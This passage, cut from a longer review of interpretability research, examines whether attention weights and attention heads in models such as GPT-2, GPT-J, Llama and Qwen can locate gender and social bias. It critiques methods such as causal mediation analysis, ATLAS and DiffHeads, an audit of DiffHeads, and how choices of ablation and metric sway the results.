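In the last row, the prompt still contains "she", and only the attention weights come from the other run. The indirect effect therefore measures the influence of the weights alone, which removing a whole head would not do. The direct effect covers everything else. For example, the model may assign a lower probability to "he was caring" than to "she was caring" regardless of the occupations in the sentence.

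The direct and indirect effects add up exactly to the total effect in this example. In a language model they may not, though in GPT-2 they nearly did.

### How much passed through attention

When Vig and colleagues changed the weights of all heads at once, the indirect effect was larger than the direct effect in every version of GPT-2 except the smallest. Most of the pronoun's influence on these sentences therefore passed through attention weights.

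In GPT-2 small, the effect was also concentrated in a few heads. Changing ten of the 144 was enough to match the effect of changing all of them, and the first six that the search selected were in layers 4 and 5. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, so part of it cancels out when all heads are changed. The researchers also appear to have selected the heads on the same sentences they used to measure the effect, which makes a small group look stronger than it would on new sentences.

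In an example sentence, one of the three heads with the largest indirect effects attended to the person who fits the stereotype, another to the words just after that person, and the third to the other person. Someone who measured only the attention to each person would have found the first head, missed the second, and probably taken the third as evidence against a stereotype. Vig and colleagues could identify all three because they measured each head's effect on the output before looking at its attention.

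Two other models that write from left to right showed similar patterns. In BERT and related models, the results depended on how the researchers scored the continuations.

### Different heads for different prompts

In *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023) searched GPT-2 small again, using simpler prompts that Vig and colleagues had used to study single neurons. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%. After "The man said that", it gave "she" 2.4% and "he" 31.5%. The ratio of "he" to "she" rose from 0.14 to 13.1, a total effect of about 93.

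Chintam and colleagues compared three ways of finding the heads responsible. The first applied causal mediation analysis to one head at a time. The second removed connections between components one by one and kept those that mattered. The third trained a mask to find a small set of heads that together changed the pronoun as much as possible. All three replaced a head's whole output, not just its attention weights.

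All three methods ranked the same five heads in their top ten, whereas three random sets of ten heads would almost never share even one. The methods were not fully independent, though, because they used the same sentences and the same kind of replacement.

Most of the selected heads were in the last layers, while Vig and colleagues had found theirs in the middle. Chintam and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the prompts. A model that has just read "she" must work out who the pronoun refers to, whereas one that is about to write a pronoun must bring information about gender from "nurse" to the end of the prompt. If so, GPT-2 has no single set of gender-bias heads, and an attention map from one task may be of little use for another.

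Retraining can also change which heads matter. In *What Changed?*, Jeoung and Diesner (2022) compared GPT-2 small with versions they had trained further to reduce gender bias or to detect toxic comments. The heads with the largest effects were in layer 0 of the original model, layers 1 and 5 of a model trained on text with the genders swapped, and layer 10 of the model trained on toxic comments.

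This doesn't show that reducing bias moved the heads. On one test of gender associations, the model trained on swapped text went from almost no bias to a score of 0.86, so it wasn't clearly less biased. Any further training might have had a similar effect on the heads. Layer 0 is also far from the middle layers that Vig and colleagues identified in the same original model, and Jeoung and Diesner don't explain the difference.

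Newer models differ in which pronouns they favour for an occupation. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), eight of ten open models gave "he" as the likeliest pronoun for an accountant, one gave "she" and one gave "they". For a cashier, five gave "he", four "she" and one "they". *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) reports that a preceding sentence containing a pronoun made pronoun probabilities unstable in every model in the study. A bias ratio from a single prompt, and the attention heads that researchers find with that prompt, may therefore be weak evidence of a model's general tendency.

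### Choosing between two people

Adiga and colleagues offer the fullest defence of reading bias from attention with their method, ATLAS (Attention-based Targeted Layer Analysis and Scaling). They developed it with prompts such as the one about the grandson and the grandfather.

They took more than 11,000 prompts from three bias benchmarks and rewrote some so that the model must choose between two people or groups. In one prompt, for example, the model must choose "Catholics" or "Protestants" to fill the blank in a sentence saying that a group "can't really be loyal Americans." The four main models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters.

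For each prompt, ATLAS works as follows:

1. It compares the output probabilities of the two people. The more likely one is the favoured person.
2. For each layer, it averages over heads the attention weight from the last token of the prompt to the favoured person.
3. It selects the three layers where this average is highest.
4. In the first of these layers, it multiplies the weights on the favoured person by a scaling factor λ. It tries up to eleven values, from 1 down to 0.01, and keeps the one that makes the two people most nearly equally likely. It then does the same in the next two layers.

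The search takes at most 33 tries per prompt, while testing every combination of values would take 1,331. For the grandfather prompt in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, the search selected a λ of 0.01 in layer 19 and 0.6 in layer 21. These values left the model with almost no preference between the two people, and a lower value in layer 21 would have reversed its original preference.

To measure the result, Adiga and colleagues convert their bias ratio b (the favoured person's probability divided by the other's) into a score and average it over prompts:

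bias score = average of exp(1 − b)

A higher score means less bias. Equal probabilities give a score of 1, a ratio of 2 gives 0.37 and a ratio of 3 gives 0.14.

### What ATLAS achieved

The score rose for every model on every benchmark. GPT-J's score rose from 0.31 to 0.75 on questions about age and from 0.26 to 0.42 on questions about disability. Adiga and colleagues report an average gain of 0.28, but their average gains for the individual models are 0.31 for GPT-J, 0.19 for GPT-2 XL, 0.17 for Llama 2 and 0.13 for Llama 3, which average 0.20.

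Perplexity rose by 0.34% on average, so the text stayed about as fluent. This figure comes from GPT-J on one benchmark, and the 2024 preprint gave 0.82%. Perplexity also doesn't measure whether the model still picks the right person when the scene does make the answer clear.

The most important evidence comes from Adiga and colleagues, who ranked all 28 layers of GPT-J by attention to the favoured person. They applied the same search to the top three, middle three and bottom three layers, and to three random layers. Changing the top three reduced the bias ratio most in all eleven categories of the benchmark, including age and religion. They conclude that bias is concentrated in particular layers and that attention can identify them.

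ATLAS also had a larger average gain (0.29) than PASTA (0.20), an existing method that Adiga and colleagues used to increase attention to the less likely person through heads chosen in advance. But the comparison was uneven, because ATLAS searched for new settings on every prompt, while PASTA seems to have used one setting for a whole category.

### A score that the method optimises

ATLAS chooses λ to bring the bias ratio close to 1, and the bias score is calculated from that ratio. The search starts from λ = 1, which changes nothing, and keeps only improvements, so the ratio should not get worse on any prompt. The rise in the score everywhere is therefore weak evidence, and so is the statistical test that found the rise highly significant. Subtracting the right amount from the favoured person's logit on each prompt would give a perfect score of 1 without involving attention.

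Adiga and colleagues recognised a similar problem in a measure they decided not to use. They considered counting a model as undecided when the two probabilities were close, but noted in the preprint that this would "favor our ATLAS method by design".

They defend searching separately on each prompt as a way to avoid overfitting to one type of prompt. But this also means that they never test a setting on prompts that weren't used to choose it.

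The comparison of layers is better evidence than the score because the random layers went through the same search. Adiga and colleagues also tested the answers GPT-J wrote to questions about age. They drew 15 answers for each prompt under each of 27 combinations of the settings that control randomness, and counted how often the model named each person. With ATLAS, the difference between the two counts shrank under 15 combinations and grew under 6, which is a much less uniform result than the bias score suggests.

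When GPT-J always gave its most likely answer, ATLAS changed that answer in 26% to 83% of prompts, depending on the category. These changes show that the intervention affects the output, but not that it makes the model fairer. If a model names the grandfather in all 100 prompts and then switches to the grandson in 83 of them, it still has a strong preference, now for the grandson.

### The gap in attention or the amount

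Adiga and colleagues compared two ways of choosing which layers of GPT-J to change. Choosing layers by attention to the favoured person alone gave an average score of 0.66, while choosing them by the gap in attention between the two people gave 0.59. The first method did better in all eleven categories. The researchers had expected the gap to work better and called it the more intuitive approach, because if bias comes from attending to one person more than the other, the layers with the largest gap should be the best ones to change.

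They suggest that layers that attend strongly to the favoured person hold more information about that person. A simpler explanation is that these layers have more attention to remove. In this invented example, each approach can change only one layer.

| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the favoured person | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Attention to the other person | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Gap | −0.02 | +0.05 |
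| Attention removed when λ = 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Selecting by the gap in attention between the two people gives layer B, while selecting by attention to the favoured person alone gives layer A, even though layer A attends slightly more to the other person. Halving the weights removes more than three times as much attention in layer A as in layer B, so changing layer A may well affect the output more.

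The same explanation could account for the comparison with the random, middle and bottom layers, which by construction tend to give the favoured person less attention. Researchers could rule it out by removing the same amount of attention in each group of layers.

Adiga and colleagues' results do support a causal claim. Lowering attention to one of two people, and changing nothing else, made the two more equally likely as answers, so that attention had helped make that person likely. But this might happen with any preference, stereotyped or not. The answer is one of the words in the prompt, and a head that copies "grandfather" into the answer copies it more weakly when it attends to the word less. If the scene said that the grandfather had never used a phone, lowering attention to him would probably also make the model less likely to name him, even though he would be the right answer. Testing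 ATLAS on such scenes would show whether it reduces bias specifically or weakens whichever answer the model prefers.

### Whether attention predicts the choice

To infer bias from an attention map, a researcher needs to know how often the model favours the person who gets more attention. Adiga and colleagues don't report this. They identify the favoured person from the output probabilities and only then look at attention, so their method doesn't require the favoured person to get more of it. Their graphs of attention by layer cover a few example prompts, too few to show how common a pattern is.

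Adiga and colleagues checked whether the order of the two people mattered. With the order reversed, GPT-J's score for questions about age was 0.295 instead of 0.309, and the other categories changed just as little. They conclude that ATLAS doesn't depend on position. But the score, like the bias ratio, doesn't show which person the model favours, so a model that always favoured the first person by three to one would score 0.14 in both orders. They could have tested for such a preference by counting how often the model favoured the same person in both orders.

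There seems to be no published replication of ATLAS or detailed reply to it.

### Attention measured after the answer

In a later study, *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) did compare attention with the model's choices. They examined whether chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step, reduces gender bias. In one question, the options were that a new male coworker is dominant, that he is submissive, or that there isn't enough information. The correct answer was always that there isn't enough information.

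For each attention head, they calculated

score = Σᵢ (aᵢₛ + aᵢₐ) × ln(aᵢₛ / aᵢₐ)

Here aᵢₛ is the attention from token i to the stereotypical option, and aᵢₐ is the attention from token i to the opposite option. A positive score means more attention to the stereotypical option, and tokens that attend strongly to either option contribute more to the score.

In three Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the sign of the score matched the answer. When a model chose the stereotypical option or its opposite, it attended more to the option it chose than to the other. When it chose the correct option, the scores were close to zero. The largest differences were in a few clusters of heads, which Pearman and colleagues say "appear to play a decisive role in answer selection".

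However, they added the model's answer to the prompt before measuring attention, so, as in Sun and Kok's experiment, the model may attend to an option because it has already chosen it. Suppose the answer token gives 0.6 of its attention to the stereotypical option and 0.1 to the other, while each of 50 earlier tokens gives them 0.012 and 0.010 respectively. The answer token then contributes 1.25 to the score, and the earlier tokens together contribute 0.20.

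For prompts without step-by-step reasoning, this would be easy to correct. Tokens in these models can't attend to later ones, so adding the answer doesn't change the attention of earlier tokens. The researchers would only need to leave the answer token out of the sum. With step-by-step reasoning, they would also need to leave out the reasoning, because it may already discuss the option the model is about to choose.

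Pearman and colleagues didn't change any attention weights either, so the match can't show that the clusters determine the answer. They acknowledge that the causal link between attention and biased output is contested.

They also trained classifiers to predict the model's answer from its internal vectors, and these did well even in layers with little attention to either option. For the smallest Qwen model, on the benchmark with the coworker question, a classifier predicted all of the model's answers from a low-attention layer, compared with 90% and 93% from two high-attention layers. The test had only about 40 questions, and the vectors came from the answer token itself, which makes the task easier. Still, the results show that a layer with low attention to the options can contain information about the choice.

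Step-by-step reasoning made attention to the two options more balanced overall, but it didn't reliably make the answers less biased. The larger general-purpose Qwen model chose the correct option less often on that benchmark when it reasoned first. The paper reports the drop as from 78% to 69% in one table and from 79% to 61% in another, so its size is uncertain.

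## Heads said to carry social bias

ATLAS used attention to choose whole layers, and causal mediation analysis tested heads by swapping their weights between two prompts. Other methods give every attention head a bias score, then remove or weaken the heads with the highest scores. Their developers report that this lowers measured bias by between a tenth and three quarters. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) audited one of these methods on two open models. It did not reproduce the reduction, and it found that the score could not separate bias from simpler features of the answers.

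Most of these scores use a head's output or a gradient rather than attention weights directly. The output also depends on the head's value vectors, and the gradient measures how strongly a result responds to a small change in the head. Both carry more information about a head's effect than attention weights do, so if they fail to identify biased heads, an attention map is unlikely to do better.

### Heads that strengthen a word association

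Yang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bias A-head?*, scored the heads of BERT, GPT-2 small and two Llama 2 models with seven billion parameters. They started from SEAT, a test of whether a model's vectors link certain words to one gender. For each word w, such as "emotional", they calculated

s(w) = average cosine with women's words − average cosine with men's words

SEAT is the difference in average s between words stereotyped as female and words stereotyped as male, divided by the standard deviation of s. A value of 0 means no association. BERT scored 1.35 and GPT-2 small 0.35.

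To score a head, Yang and colleagues multiplied its output by a number m, normally 1, and calculated how SEAT responds to m:

bias score = ∂|SEAT| / ∂m

Removing a head with a score of 0.05 should lower SEAT by about 0.05, if SEAT changes at a constant rate as m is reduced to 0. For gender, 45 of BERT's 144 heads had positive scores.

They also checked whether high-scoring heads attend differently to men and women. In one sentence from a Reddit forum, the normalised attention from "emotional" to "women" in a high-scoring BERT head was 0.0167, and it fell to 0.0073 when "women" was replaced with "men". In a sample of 500, heads with positive scores gave significantly more attention to the original gender word than to its replacement, while the other heads did not. The results were similar for GPT-2, and for race in BERT.

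This links the bias score to attention weights. However, the researchers made the altered sentences by swapping words in sentences that people had written, so the heads may be responding to how often two words occur together rather than to a stereotype. Repeating the swap with words that carry no stereotype would have tested this.

Next, they removed heads from BERT. The last column of the table gives a version of perplexity adapted to BERT.

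| Heads removed | SEAT | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 4.09 |
| 3 with the highest scores | 1.21 | 4.16 |
| 3 with the lowest scores | 1.39 | 4.20 |
| 3 at random | 1.36 | 4.13 |
| All 45 with positive scores | 1.21 | 5.75 |
| 45 at random | 1.46 | 5.80 |

Removing the three lowest-scoring heads was an inverse control. These heads had negative scores, so removing them should have raised SEAT, and it did. The ranking therefore has some predictive value, but the largest reduction in SEAT was only 10%, and removing 42 more heads did not reduce it further.

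Deriving the score from SEAT and then testing it with SEAT is also somewhat circular. Yang and colleagues recognised this and added a second metric, which compares the probabilities BERT assigns to "she" and "he" in sentences such as "she is emotional", adjusted for each pronoun's baseline probability.

| Heads removed | Career and family | Maths and arts | Science and arts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 1.23 | 0.97 |
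| Top 10 | 1.39 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Top 20 | 1.38 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Top 30 | 1.23 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Top 40 | 1.31 | 1.06 | 0.33 |
| All 45 | 1.57 | 0.99 | 0.62 |

Removing the top ten heads reduced only one of the three associations. The link between gender and career or family rose and fell as more heads were removed. It never fell below 1.23, and it was stronger with all 45 heads removed than with none removed. The paper reports no results for removing random heads on this metric, so some of the reductions may come from general damage to the model.

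### Removing only part of a head

A head that responds to gender may also have a useful function, such as linking a pronoun to the right person. Jahan (2026), in *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads*, therefore developed ROBIN, a method that removes only part of each selected head's output. ROBIN uses WinoBias sentences in two versions, one with "he" and one with "she".

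ROBIN scores each head by how much small changes in its attention weights affect the model's error in predicting the pronoun. For each of the top 20 heads, it then finds the four directions in which the head's output differs most between the two versions, and subtracts the part of the output along those directions.

Jahan measured bias as the average difference, in percentage points, between the probabilities of the two pronouns. This difference fell from 45.97 to 19.14 in BERT and from 15.34 to 9.78 in GPT-2. GPT-2's perplexity rose from 71 to 76, but it rose to 96 when Jahan removed the top 20 heads entirely.

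These figures don't establish that the heads carry a stereotype. ROBIN averages the response for "he" and "she" instead of comparing them, so a head that affects both pronouns equally can score highly. The gap between the two pronouns' probabilities can also shrink while their ratio stays the same. If the probabilities of "he" and "she" fall from 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.3 and 0.1, the gap halves, but "he" is still three times as likely.

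On StereoSet, a separate test, all four models preferred the stereotyped sentence slightly more often, with GPT-2's rate rising from 60.2% to 61.7%. Jahan acknowledges using the same WinoBias data to choose the heads, find the directions and measure the gap, and presents the heads as candidates for further testing, not as a causal explanation.

### A score that does use attention weights

Hossain, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Inclusive Language Models*, are an exception, because they score heads by their attention weights. They take the largest attention weight in each head and correlate it, over many prompts, with a measure of how much the scene in the prompt changes the model's answer:

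context influence = Σ P(answer with scene) × ln [P(answer with scene) / P(answer without scene)]

The sum runs over the answer options. One scene mentions a frustrating grandfather and daughter, and the question is who probably has an okay memory. The options are the grandfather, the daughter and "unknown".

Context influence doesn't distinguish bias from accurate reading. Suppose each option has a probability of one third without the scene, and the scene raises one option to 90% and lowers the other two to 5% each. Context influence is then 0.70 whether the model relied on a stereotype or found an answer the scene states.

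The attention part of the score also has a problem. In a model that writes from left to right, the first token can attend only to itself, so that attention weight is always 1. Taken literally, the formula therefore gives every head a maximum of 1 on every prompt, and a value that never varies can't be correlated with anything. Hossain and colleagues presumably excluded some weights, but the formula doesn't specify which ones.

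They then shrink the query, key and value matrices of the selected heads, which changes both where a head attends and what it passes on. On BBQ, a set of questions about social groups, the bias score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 0.68 to 0.48. Further training on balanced examples lowered it to 0.40, while that training alone would have lowered it to 0.54. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the score fell from 0.34 to 0.25, and to 0.21 with the further training.

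This bias score is the share of questions on which the model doesn't give the expected unstereotyped answer. A model can therefore lower its bias score by getting better at answering questions, and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose in all five models.

### DiffHeads

In *Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) asked eight models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, to choose between social groups, for example whether men or women are more trustworthy. On average, about 52% of answers were unfair when the prompt asked for a direct answer, compared with 9% when it asked for step-by-step reasoning. To explain the difference, they proposed that a few "bias heads" are active in direct answers and mostly inactive during reasoning.

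Their method, DiffHeads, has three steps:

1. Collect answers to the same questions with both prompts, and have another language model label each answer fair or unfair.
2. Score every head separately on the fair and the unfair answers.
3. Set to zero the output of heads that rank highly for unfair answers but not for fair ones.

The score is

S = average over answer tokens r of ([oᵣ · v]₊)²

Here oᵣ is what the head adds to the residual stream at token r, and v is an average vector for the first few tokens of the answer. The brackets with a plus sign turn negative values into 0. If the products at three tokens are 2, −3 and 1, the score is (4 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 1.67. A head scores highly when its output points in the same direction as the opening of the answer. The formula doesn't refer to social groups, so any connection with bias has to come from the labels.

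The table shows the share of unfair answers when the prompt asked for a direct answer. The two-turn version split the question over two messages.

| Model | Turns | Before | After DiffHeads | After removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 57.9% | 28.5% | 68.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 31.7% | 10.8% | 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 47.5% | 18.7% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 83.1% | 53.6% | 85.3% |

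Overall, unfair answers fell by 49%. Han and colleagues say the models stayed almost as capable as before, though Llama's accuracy on a knowledge test fell from 58.8% to 52.1%.

Their instructions to the judging model define a fair answer as a refusal to choose or a fair explanation, and count choosing a group as unfair. A model that picked men half the time and women the other half would therefore be rated 100% unfair, even though it prefers neither. This rating measures a model's willingness to choose, not a behavioural bias towards one group, though choosing at all may be objectionable.

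An early test of the bias heads is also hard to interpret. Han and colleagues used attention scores to tag heads in Qwen's last layer as biased or fair, then removed them. Removing the heads tagged as biased changed the share of unfair answers by up to 18 percentage points when the model answered directly and up to 60 when it reasoned. Removing the heads tagged as fair changed it by at most 2 and 7 points, respectively. But they describe the larger changes as increases in unfairness, when removing a source of bias should reduce it. Their graph shows only the absolute size of each change, so readers can't tell from it whether unfairness rose or fell.

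### Reproducing the method

Alam ran DiffHeads on the same two models, using 60 questions with both prompts. The prompts also included an instruction to play a role, which made the model much more likely to choose a group. A set of rules labelled an answer unfair if it committed to one group, fair if it declined or hedged, and unclassifiable otherwise. Alam also labelled 120 answers by hand without seeing the automatic labels, and the two sets of labels agreed 87% of the time.

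The difference in behaviour was easy to reproduce. When the models answered directly, 80% of Qwen's classifiable responses and 78% of Llama's were unfair. These shares fell to 23% and 17% when the models reasoned step by step.

Alam then standardised the scores within each layer and selected the heads that were among the top 20 for unfair answers but not for fair ones. This gave ten heads in each model. Reversing the rule gave the heads that ranked highly only for fair answers.

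### Why length looked like the answer

An answer that chooses a group is usually shorter than one that declines to choose. In Qwen, unfair answers averaged 35 tokens and fair ones 105. The score might therefore pick out heads that are active in short answers.

To check, Alam compared two maps of the heads. One showed how much higher each head scored on unfair answers than on fair ones. The other showed how much higher each head scored on long answers than on short ones, ignoring the fairness labels. The rank correlation between the maps was −0.950 in Qwen and −0.768 in Llama, so heads that scored higher on unfair answers tended to score higher on short ones. Of the ten heads most associated with unfair answers, nine in Qwen and eight in Llama were also among the ten most associated with short answers.

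Further checks gave similar results. The correlation hardly changed when Alam calculated every score from only 12 tokens, and it was −0.970 when the analysis used only direct answers and a milder role. But unfair answers were short in all of these data, so none of the checks could show whether unfairness or shortness mattered.

### Separating length from the label

Alam then added two prompts to break the connection. One asked the model to state its choice and explain it in detail, which produced long unfair answers. The other asked for one short sentence, which produced short fair ones. The questions, the role and the ten heads stayed the same. This test covered only one model, apparently Qwen, and gave 220 classifiable answers.

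| Prompt | Answers | Correlation of score with length | Correlation of score with unfair label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60 | −0.679 | 0.780 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 40 | 0.224 | 0.615 |
| Choice with detailed explanation | 60 | −0.277 | 0.387 |
| One short sentence | 60 | −0.025 | 0.725 |

With all four prompts pooled, the score still had a correlation of −0.758 with length. Within single prompts, the score's relationship with length was inconsistent, while its relationship with the label was always positive. Among the one-sentence answers, length explained 1% of the variation in the score. Alam had predicted before the test that the heads would track length and not the label, and reports that the prediction about the label failed.

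The one-sentence answers averaged only ten tokens and hardly varied in length, but the score still varied with the label, so length isn't the whole explanation.

The prompt the model received was the best single predictor of the score, explaining 64% of the variation, compared with 52% for length and label together. The prompts' effects didn't consistently rise or fall with length. They were positive for the one-sentence prompt (about 10 tokens) and the reasoning prompt (about 384), but negative for the detailed explanation (about 165). The prompts differed in wording, format and the position of the instruction, so the test can't show which of these mattered.

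### The label or the group's name

The consistent correlation with the unfair label doesn't establish that these are bias heads, because the label is closely tied to whether an answer contains a group word. An answer that chooses men nearly always contains the word "men", while a short refusal might only say that trustworthiness doesn't depend on gender. Among the 60 one-sentence answers, the label matched the presence of a group word in 59, a correlation of 0.95.

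The group word and the label are almost identical variables, so the data can't show whether the heads respond to an unfair choice or simply help to write the name of a group. Length and the group word together explained 53.4% of the variation in the score among these answers, compared with 55.0% for length and the label. For the same reason, Alam doesn't interpret this difference.

Different questions might show whether the heads carry social bias. If they scored just as highly when a model chose between silk and wool, for example, they would be involved in choosing or naming an option, not in social bias. More answers of the same kind wouldn't help, since the labelling rule requires an unfair answer to name a group.

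Alam argues that methods based on matched sentences, such as those of Jahan and of Yang and colleagues, avoid the problem of length but have a similar problem with individual words. When two sentences differ only in "he" and "she", a head that registers the pronoun's gender for purely grammatical reasons may look biased.

### What removing the heads did

Removing the selected heads might still reduce unfair answers, even if the score doesn't measure bias. Alam tested this on 80 new questions. Han and colleagues don't specify which layer's vectors to use for v, so Alam tried both the final layer and the head's own layer. The two versions selected quite different heads.

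| Model | Layer used for v | Unfair before | Unfair after | Unfair to fair | Fair to unfair | Unclassifiable after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Final | 76.2% | 77.5% | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen | Own | 76.2% | 87.3% | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Llama | Own | 70.8% | 79.5% | 3 | 11 | 7 |
| Llama | Final | 70.8% | 58.2% | – | – | 25 |

Unfair answers became more common in the first three rows, though only the second change was statistically significant. Self-repair could hide how much these heads contribute to bias in the intact model, but it would also make removing them a poor way to reduce that bias.

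As a positive control, Alam removed the opposite set. Without those heads, Qwen made a choice on 8 of the 19 questions it had previously declined. Llama did so on 13 questions, and neither model declined a question it had previously answered. Chance would very rarely produce such a one-sided result (p = 0.00003). When the opposite set was chosen with the other version of v, Qwen made 8 such changes and Llama made 16, with a single change the other way.

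The procedure can therefore detect the effect of removing ten heads. But in Qwen, when v came from the head's own layer, removing the supposed bias heads also turned eight refusals into choices. If both sets of heads support refusals, the score doesn't separate heads that cause unfair answers from heads that prevent them.

Alam removed ten random sets of heads from each model, matched by layer to the original selection. Among the sets whose removal did not produce too much unclassifiable text, the share of unfair answers ranged from 64% to 100% in Qwen and from 60% to 89% in Llama. A comparison with only one random set could therefore make almost any selection look good or bad.

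### Broken text that looked like progress

Only the last row of the table shows a change in the direction that Han and colleagues reported, a fall of 12.7 points before rounding. But 25 of the 80 answers (31%) were unclassifiable. Alam had set a limit of 20% for such answers and therefore excluded the result, treating the fall as damage to the model rather than a reduction in bias.

The 58.2% is 32 unfair answers out of the 55 that the rules could classify. Counting the other 25 as fair would have lowered the figure to 40%, which would look like a major success.

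The unclassifiable answers don't fully explain the fall, since the rate was also lower among the remaining 55. Some of those 55 may also have been damaged. Alam found such damage in an earlier test, where removing one random set of heads from Qwen stopped 19 answers from counting as unfair. Fourteen of the 19 were visibly broken, with errors such as "the the north", compared with 20 of the other 81.

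Producing broken text can also improve a model's scores on other bias measures. Alam points to a study by Dasu and colleagues in which a randomly pruned model had the best bias score in one comparison, although its perplexity was about a million times that of the original model.

Changing the prompt had a much larger effect than removing heads. On 61 questions, Qwen gave unfair answers 96.7% of the time when it had a role to play and answered directly. Without the role, the rate fell 78.7 points to 18.0%. Removing the selected heads didn't change the rate, with a margin of error of 6.3 points.

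### How strong the audit is

The audit is much smaller than the original study. Alam used 60 questions to select the heads, compared with the 2,516 that Han and colleagues collected. The selection seems stable, because each half of the answers gave nearly the same map of heads. With 80 test questions, the audit could have missed a small reduction, but not a drop by half like the one in the original results.

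Both models ran compressed to four bits per parameter, and Alam didn't test whether this affects the scores. One person labelled all the answers used to check the rules. The rules also apply only to the first 250 characters of an answer, and removing the selected heads more than doubled the average answer length. Alam estimates that correcting for this would make the selected heads look worse, but the estimate is based on very few answers.

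The best argument for the original result is that Alam may not have removed the same heads. Han and colleagues leave v unclear and don't state how many heads they removed. Their text describes heads that rank highly for unfair answers but not for fair ones, while their equation takes the highest-scoring heads. Alam followed the text and could not check this choice against the original code.

The original reductions are also unlikely to be luck. With direct answers, they ranged from 21 to 30 points, while none of Alam's usable random sets lowered the rate by more than about 12. Broken text could explain part of the difference, because the judging model had to label every answer fair or unfair. But Llama still solved 82% of maths problems after DiffHeads, down from 86%, so the method had not broken the model in general.

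Alam doesn't rule out that attention heads play a part in social bias. In the models that judge pairs of answers, removing selected heads reduced position bias far more than removing random ones. Position bias is easier to test than social bias because researchers can swap the two answers and see whether the verdict changes, without deciding which answers count as fair.

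## What a sound causal test needs

Interventions give better evidence about causes than attention weights alone, but they can mislead too. The result can depend on what researchers substitute for the part they remove and on how they score the answer, and even a clear effect may fit several explanations.

### What to put in a removed head's place

The simplest ablation sets a head's output to zero. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that zero is an arbitrary value, which can put a model in a state far from any it normally reaches. A head's output usually has a constant part, which later layers may rely on, and a part that varies between prompts. As *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains, zeroing removes both parts, while mean ablation, which inserts the head's average output, removes only the variation. Resample ablation inserts the head's output from another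 prompt, so the model receives a value the head actually produces.

In this invented example, a model decides whether to invite an applicant. One head raises the logit of "yes" relative to "no" by 3.2 for men and 2.8 for women. The rest of the model lowers it by 2.6 for men and 3.0 for women, so the head causes half of the total difference of 0.8 between men and women.

| Treatment of the head | "Yes" for men | "Yes" for women | Gap in probability | Gap in logits |
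|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 45% | 20 points | 0.8 |
| Mean ablation | 60% | 50% | 10 points | 0.4 |
| Resample ablation, on average | 60% | 50% | 10 points | 0.4 |
| Zero ablation | 7% | 5% | 2 points | 0.4 |

Zeroing the head seems to remove nine tenths of the bias when measured in probabilities, but only because the model now rejects nearly everyone. The gap in logits gives the right answer here, but it might not in a real model, where later layers would also react to the missing constant.

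In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show that common interventions often move a model's vectors outside their normal range. Some of these shifts don't affect the output, but others activate pathways that are inactive in normal use.

The choice of prompts matters in mean ablation, because the average keeps whatever those prompts have in common. An average over men's applications alone would preserve the information that the applicant is a man. Ablating the first token also requires care, since many heads use it as an attention sink. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) leaves that position unchanged.

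The choice between zero and mean ablation sometimes makes little difference. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five selected heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on maths problems by 41% with zero ablation and 36% with mean ablation. Removing five random heads lowered it by about 6%. Agreement between methods suggests that the result doesn't depend on which one is used, and checking for it takes little extra work.

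### How the prompts and the metric change the result

Activation patching uses values from a second prompt, so its results can depend on how that prompt is made. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares two methods, swapping a key word for a similar one and adding random noise to the word's vector. In tests of how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, the peak effect of patching in the middle layers was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping.

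The sentences about Mary and John suggest why. The name mover heads in GPT-2 small normally attended mainly to "Mary", but with noise on the second "John" they gave 0.26 of their attention to "Mary" and 0.21 to "John". So the noise disrupted the heads' normal operation as well as removing information. Swapping the names kept the attention pattern but reversed the names' roles.

The results also depended on which words were changed. Changing the second "John" revealed at most one of the three name movers, while changing the first "John" and "Mary" revealed all three with almost every technique.

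Probability was a poor metric for finding heads that make the right answer less likely. After a swap, "Mary" had a probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. One of the two negative name mover heads therefore went undetected when measured by probability, but showed up in the difference between the two names' logits. Zhang and Nanda, who tested models with up to six billion parameters, recommend swapping words and measuring logit differences.

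Researchers can also check a result by varying the prompt that supplies the values. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses a second source prompt that follows the same rule with different words. If the effect remains, it can't depend on the particular words. In a study of applications, researchers could copy a head's output from a prompt with "Ryan" and then from one with "Greg" to see whether the effect depends on gender or on one name.

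### Effects that do not add up

Researchers can copy an attention head's output from the man's run into the woman's, or the reverse. Suppose the man's application scores 1.0 and the woman's 0.4. Copying the woman's head output into the man's run lowers his score to 0.5. Copying the man's into the woman's run raises her score to 0.5. The head seems to cause five sixths of the gap in the first test and one sixth in the second.

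Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call the difference between these two effects an interaction:

interaction = (1.0 − 0.5) − (0.5 − 0.4) = 0.4

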